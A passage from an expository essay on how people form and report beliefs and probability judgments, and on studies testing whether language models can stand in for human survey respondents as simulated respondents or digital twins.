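*Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival model that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory without assuming quantum effects in the brain. Its main idea is that judging one event changes the state of mind in which a person judges the next, so the order of the judgements matters. Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,451 Americans, who each made 78 judgements about the 2020 presidential election. The quantum model predicted these judgements better than a model in which errors come from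 small samples from memory. Huang and Busemeyer found that it also did better than Costello and Watts's model, though it had limitations too.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5 in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. GPT-5 rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone or than B alone in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. When people gave probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state, the total was off from 100% by 25 points on average. GPT-5's total was almost always 100%, perhaps because it had access to its last seven answers.

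What people report is therefore clearly incoherent. Whether the beliefs behind the reports are incoherent too is still an open question.

### Opinions formed during the interview

Survey researchers usually assume that people answer by reporting opinions they already have. The political scientist Philip Converse came to doubt this after studying Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If some people have fixed opinions and the rest in effect toss a coin, then about 30% have fixed opinions, because 30% plus half of the other 70% is 65%.

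Converse found that people's 1956 answers on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business matched their 1958 and 1960 answers about equally well. If people had gradually changed their minds, the 1956 answers should have matched those from 1958 better. He concluded that many of the answers expressed "non-attitudes", given by people who had no opinion but didn't want to admit it.

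Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions. Someone with a steady, moderate view may agree with a vague statement one year and disagree the next. Correcting for this makes opinions look far more stable. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later suggested that most people have several conflicting considerations about an issue and base their answers on whichever come to mind. Norby thinks people form credences in much the same way.

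Survey answers can be unreliable even when the question isn't vague. When George Bishop and his colleagues asked people about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion. Small changes in wording can also affect answers. In 1940, 75% of Americans with an opinion said that the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 54% said that it should forbid them. In Jessica's satirical dialogue in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, an audience objects to talk of language models' beliefs, and the speaker replies that people's reported beliefs also depend on how researchers ask.

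Other people have an opinion but report a different one. In 2017, researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's inauguration that year and Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, which was visibly smaller, presumably to show support for him. John Bullock and colleagues tested for this kind of partisan cheering by paying people small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics. Payment cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half, and by about 80% when "don't know" also earned money. So some people had been cheering, and others had guessed in their party's favour because they didn't know the answer. Payment may also lead people to give whatever answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. In studies of political rumours, Adam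 Berinsky found little sign that people who endorsed the rumours were insincere.

Sincere answers can mislead as well. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, Schwitzgebel (2022) describes parents who say that their children's happiness matters more than their success at school, but don't live that way. He thinks questionnaires measure what people say, which can be very different from what they believe about values like these. A language model that imitates survey answers will copy the answers people make up on the spot and those they give to support their side, along with their actual opinions.

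### More than one kind of state

A visitor on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may be sure it is safe and still tremble. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an "alief". It combines an impression of height with fear and an urge to get off, and it responds to habit and appearances rather than evidence. If the visitor believed the glass would break, she wouldn't have stepped onto it. Similarly, many people hesitate to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, even though they know it is fudge.

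Critics reply that impressions, fears and urges are already familiar, and that grouping them under a new name explains nothing more. That seems fair for the walkway, where ordinary fear is enough to explain the visitor's reaction. But a robot helping her across would still need to record her fear separately from her belief, because it couldn't predict that she would freeze halfway if it stored only "thinks the walkway is safe".

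Neil Van Leeuwen draws a similar distinction between factual beliefs and "religious credences". He argues that factual beliefs guide people in every setting, support their other reasoning and tend to give way to evidence, while religious credences guide people mainly in sacred settings and help to define who belongs to a group. ("Credence" here does not mean a degree of probability.) In Madagascar, Rita Astuti and Paul Harris found that people were more likely to say a dead man could still see, hear or remember after a story about his tomb than after one about his corpse in a hospital.

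The philosopher Neil Levy objects that ordinary factual beliefs also vary with the setting. Some religious attitudes guide people everywhere. A Jehovah's Witness, for example, may refuse a blood transfusion in a hospital at the risk of death. The two kinds of attitude may therefore differ only in degree, and an attitude with religious content does not necessarily belong to the second kind.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert questioned a more basic assumption, that people can consider a claim before they accept it. He attributed to Spinoza the view that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. Eric Mandelbaum goes further. Schwitzgebel describes him as holding that anyone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it, even after rejecting it as absurd, while also believing that dogs are not made of paper.

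In one of Gilbert's experiments, people read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and then learned whether each was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted them. Interruptions made people misremember false statements as true more often, but had no comparable effect on their memory of true ones. We would expect this if people accept a statement first and need extra effort to reject it.

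But nobody in the experiment knew any Hopi, and knowing that a translation is wrong is of little use. Uri Hasson and colleagues found no bias toward remembering false statements as true when the statements were informative if false. One example is the claim that someone owns a television, because it is more surprising to learn that a person doesn't own one than that they do. Other studies found that the bias shrank or vanished when people could answer "unsure", or when they had enough background knowledge to judge a claim's plausibility. People may also remember a sentence, forget the label "false", and guess that it was true. This would be a failure of memory, and it wouldn't show that they believed the sentence when they read it.

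A program can add every incoming sentence to its knowledge base and delete the bad ones later, or it can check each sentence before adding it. Standard AGM revision accepts whatever it receives, as people do in Gilbert's account. The evidence suggests people can accept first or check first, depending on what they know and how much attention they can spare.

### Whether everyone has the same concept of belief

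The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer, a people of what is now South Sudan, had no word for "I believe". Rodney Needham argued from such cases in 1972 that belief is a concept some cultures have and others lack, rather than a universal human capacity. But a missing word doesn't establish this, since people can keep track of what others wrongly think without having a verb for it. In 2005, researchers gave a false-belief task to children in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand, and in all five places most passed by about the age of five. In later work in Samoa, many children didn't pass until several years after that age, so the age seems to depend on the culture or the test.

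Languages also differ in their words for belief. Mandarin has a verb, *yǐwéi*, that usually implies that the belief is false. Using it in a false-belief question hints at the answer, so a translated theory-of-mind test may be easier than the original. Van Leeuwen and colleagues asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences with their language's closest equivalents of "think" and "believe". In all five countries, people tended to choose "think" for matters of fact and "believe" for religious claims. Philosophers and programmers who use "believe" for both are using it partly as a technical term.

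### Description, idealisation and norm

A Bayesian network can describe how a person's confidence changes, idealise that change by deliberately leaving something out, or serve as a norm for how confidence ought to change. The Linda experiment is evidence against it only as a description. Mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic, and people who break the rules of probability may likewise still have reason to follow them. The Dutch book argument is meant to show that they do.

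An idealisation works if people do roughly what it describes and we can add back what it omits. Physicists, for example, first calculate how a ball rolls without friction, then correct for friction. If Costello and Watts are right, coherent probability is an idealisation that can be corrected with a single number, d, but if Holton is right, it isn't an idealisation, because people don't have credences for it to simplify. *Lack of Attitude* (2026) applies the idea of idealisation to belief in general, proposing that when we say what someone believes, we are offering a useful, simplified model of their unconscious dispositions rather than reporting a lasting state.

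A model that suits one of these purposes can give bad results when used for another. Suppose a patient has missed at most one dose this week, and his memory supports a 1% probability that he missed it on any given day. If his recall follows Costello and Watts's model, with the noise rate d at 0.05, he will say about 6% on average when the nursing robot asks about a single day, and about 11% when it asks about the whole week. A robot that adds up the daily answers without correcting them will get 41%, and may call a doctor unnecessarily. To estimate whether he missed a dose, it should correct each answer for noise, which brings the total back to 7%. But to predict what he will tell the nurse about the whole week, it should use the uncorrected 11%.

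## Language models standing in for people's opinions

A hospital that wants to know whether its patients would accept a nursing robot can ask them, or it can describe each patient to a language model and have the model answer in the patient's place. Researchers call a model used this way a simulated respondent, or a digital twin if it represents a particular person.

### Building a simulated respondent

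The simplest version needs only a short prompt. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, built twins of 341 people who had taken part in an earlier study:

1. *Describe the person.* They put a participant's demographic details and personality scores into the context and told the model that it was this person. Other researchers supply a long interview or hundreds of the person's earlier answers.
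2. *Ask a new question.* The model rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).
3. *Compare the answers.* The researchers set the model's ratings beside the ones that the participants had given.

Describing the person assumes that a profile can stand in for them, though two people with the same profile can disagree. Asking the question treats an answer as a belief. This is risky even with people, who make up some of their survey answers on the spot. A model's answer may also reflect what the model can work out for itself. Two thirds of the statements in this study were false. People gave them an average rating of 2.25, while the six reasoning models averaged 1.45, perhaps because they were better at spotting false statements. If so, the models were partly judging the statements themselves instead of predicting what the participants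 thought.

The comparison can go wrong too, because many researchers check only whether the averages match.

### Matching an average and matching a person

Suppose five patients rate their agreement with "I would let a robot bring me my pills" from 1 to 7, and a hospital tries three simulations.

| | Patients | Simulation A | Simulation B | Simulation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
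| Ben | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Eve | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Exactly right | | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average error | | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Correlation with the patients | | None (no variation) | 0 | 1 |

Simulation A gets the average right but four of the five patients wrong, and it doesn't show that they disagree. Simulation B gets both the average and the spread right, so the hospital would correctly expect two patients to object, but it would expect Ben and Eve instead of Ben and Ann. Simulation C overstates every patient's enthusiasm but puts the patients in the right order. The best simulation depends on whether the hospital is deciding how many robots to buy or whose room to send one to.

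In the study by Proma and colleagues, Llama 3 70B's average rating was 2.21, close to people's 2.25, and its ratings were almost as spread out as theirs. But none of the 12 models' ratings had a correlation above 0.31 with those of the individuals they were simulating.

### Interviews with a thousand people

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which the team has since revised using a newer model. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

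Claude Opus 5.5 then answered 150 of the survey questions as each person. The researchers withheld the person's answer to the question the model was predicting and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the predicted answer | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
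| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants' answers and given both | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics added almost nothing to the commonest answer, while people's own accounts of their lives added a lot.

People usually quote a figure of 85% from this project, which comes from an earlier version. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not the share of answers that matched. The same calculation on the new results gives 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but always choosing the most common answer would score 75% on this measure. It is more informative to say that the best prompted simulation covered two thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency.

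A simulation can also match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Someone who gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will repeat herself with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but a simulation that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

Some of the success came from looking up answers in the interviews, which stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such predictions are legitimate, but they concern the facts of someone's life more than their opinions.

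The simulations did much worse on the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulation that used both interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Interviews and surveys evidently predict how people will answer another survey better than they predict what people will do with money. A dispositionalist would count both survey answers and choices in the games as evidence of what someone believes, although generosity in a game also depends on what the person wants.

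Three members of the team have since founded Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation, and a fourth owns part of it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Five distortions

A second team, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with people who had already answered over 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and preferences, and gave GPT-4.1 all of each person's answers so it could act as that person's digital twin. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

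To measure accuracy, they divided the average error by the length of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. Simulation A in the hospital example has an average error of 1.2 on a scale 6 points long, so its accuracy is 0.8.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
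| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers therefore made the twins slightly better at ranking people and hardly any better at predicting what a given person would say. Peng and colleagues trace the errors to five distortions:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- *Stereotyping.* The twins' answers were closer to those of twins with only demographic information than to those of the people themselves.
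- *Representation bias.* The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- *Ideological bias.* The twins gave more trusting answers about other people and more favourable ones about hiring by algorithm.
- *Hyper-rationality.* On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to know them when people didn't.

The last distortion causes the most trouble for anyone who wants to represent beliefs. If a patient mistakes his warfarin for aspirin, his twin might well identify the tablets correctly, which would make it no help in predicting what he will do with them. The twins could also be irrational in ways that people are not. They strongly preferred default options in a famous experiment that was probably described in the model's training data, but showed no such preference in a new experiment designed to test the same thing.

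Park and colleagues looked for distortions of this kind in their own data and found most of them when the models were given only demographics. Adding the interview and survey answers roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured. For example, the spread of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the spread of people's answers. Hyper-rationality in the games did not decrease.

The two studies probably disagree mainly because they asked different kinds of questions. Park's team used standard survey questions and, in the best condition, gave the model the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. Peng's team asked about new situations. A newer model may also have helped Park's team, but Peng's team tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did much better than GPT-4.1.

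A defender can also say that the new questions were hard for any method. Peng's team trained a conventional statistical model on the same background information plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it was predicting, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins reached about 0.20 without seeing anyone's answer to the question. Part of the problem, then, is that 500 answers about a person don't reveal much about how that person will react to something new.

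### Simulating a change of mind

Some researchers also let simulated people argue with one another, to study how opinions spread or polarise. Such a simulation has to accurately model both what people believe and how their beliefs change.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a single step of this process. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments, gave their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they found them. Six models received the same comments, along with each person's first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, and predicted the person's second answer and ranking.

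On average, five of the six models were not clearly biased in either direction. GPT-5-Mini's average was the closest to people's, 0.011 points away, because its large errors in both directions cancelled out. Its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result of the six.

The models also differed from people in three consistent ways. They predicted too many neutral views and, with few exceptions, too few strong ones. They changed their answers more often than people but by smaller amounts, whereas people usually either kept their answers or changed them by more. Their rankings of the comments had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04 to 0.02). Each model tended to rank the same comments highly whoever it was simulating, while people disagreed about which were convincing.

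The models' accuracy depended mostly on being given each person's first answer. When they had to guess it from the rest of the profile, all six got both the first and the second views significantly wrong. Removing the demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference to the three models that the researchers tested this way. A program that repeated each person's first answer would be right about everyone who hadn't changed their mind, so a model's success when given that answer is weak evidence that it can simulate persuasion.

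This matters most for simulations with many rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's output. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which the views each round starts from become less and less like any that real people hold.

In the study by Proma and colleagues, participants and their language-model twins saw other people's ratings and could revise their own. For people, the correlation between how far their rating was from the others and how far they then moved it was about 0.32. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55. A crowd simulated this way would probably agree too easily. But other simulations have produced more polarisation than expected, so the error may not always go the same way.

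### Which uses survive

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used language models to predict Dutch people's survey answers from the same people's answers before 2023. The best combination of model and method predicted the exact answer 54% of the time, compared with 48% for a model given no information about the respondent. The match between the predicted and actual distributions of answers improved much more. But when the researchers grouped people with similar answers, and did the same with the simulated respondents, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common. A company that used simulations to divide its customers into types would probably find types that don't exist.

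The simulations did best on questions about family, politics and religion, and on those that most people answer alike. They did worst on rare opinions. Jia and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to design surveys and test questions early on. This seems right, because researchers can find confusing questions before paying for the survey, and a mistake at that stage does little harm.

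Predicting which way groups differ also looks feasible, but predicting by how much looks harder. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, built without individual records, that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time. When Pew Research Center tested digital twins against its own polls, the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). They also estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026).

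Experiments show the same pattern. Across five of them, the best prompted simulations by Park and colleagues distinguished large effects from small ones well (correlation 0.92), but typically made the effects 4.9 times too large. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who planned a study from such a simulation would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

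Defenders reply that the alternative is often no data. Simulations are fast and cheap, and they can test hundreds of wordings and explore situations that it would be unethical to put people in. Some also expect specialised systems to do better. In *Mind the Gaps*, a paper from the simulation company Semilattice, Dahiya (2026) argues that training a model to be an agreeable assistant makes it worse at imitating a varied population, and proposes separate models for narrow groups. One such system, for small merchants who take card payments, had a median accuracy of 0.775 on the measure that Peng's team used. However, an AI model had extracted many of the test questions and their answers from public text, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with merchants' own survey answers.

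Simulating people's opinions is useful for exploration but a poor replacement for a poll. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of their twins' answers was about as accurate as the average from ten real people, and ten people are easy to recruit. Adding more twins would hardly help, since most of the error was systematic. Simulation is even less suitable for decisions about individuals. If the nursing robot needs to know whether Ann will accept her pills from it, asking her is better than relying on a profile of her.

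Better models may shrink these errors. Fine-tuning has already reduced most of the distortions that Park's team measured, though not the hyper-rationality in the games. But Pew Research Center holds that a poll is meant to ask real people for their views, which even a perfectly accurate prediction doesn't do. Researchers also have a practical reason to keep asking people, because a simulation built from last year's interviews won't reflect any changes of mind since then.
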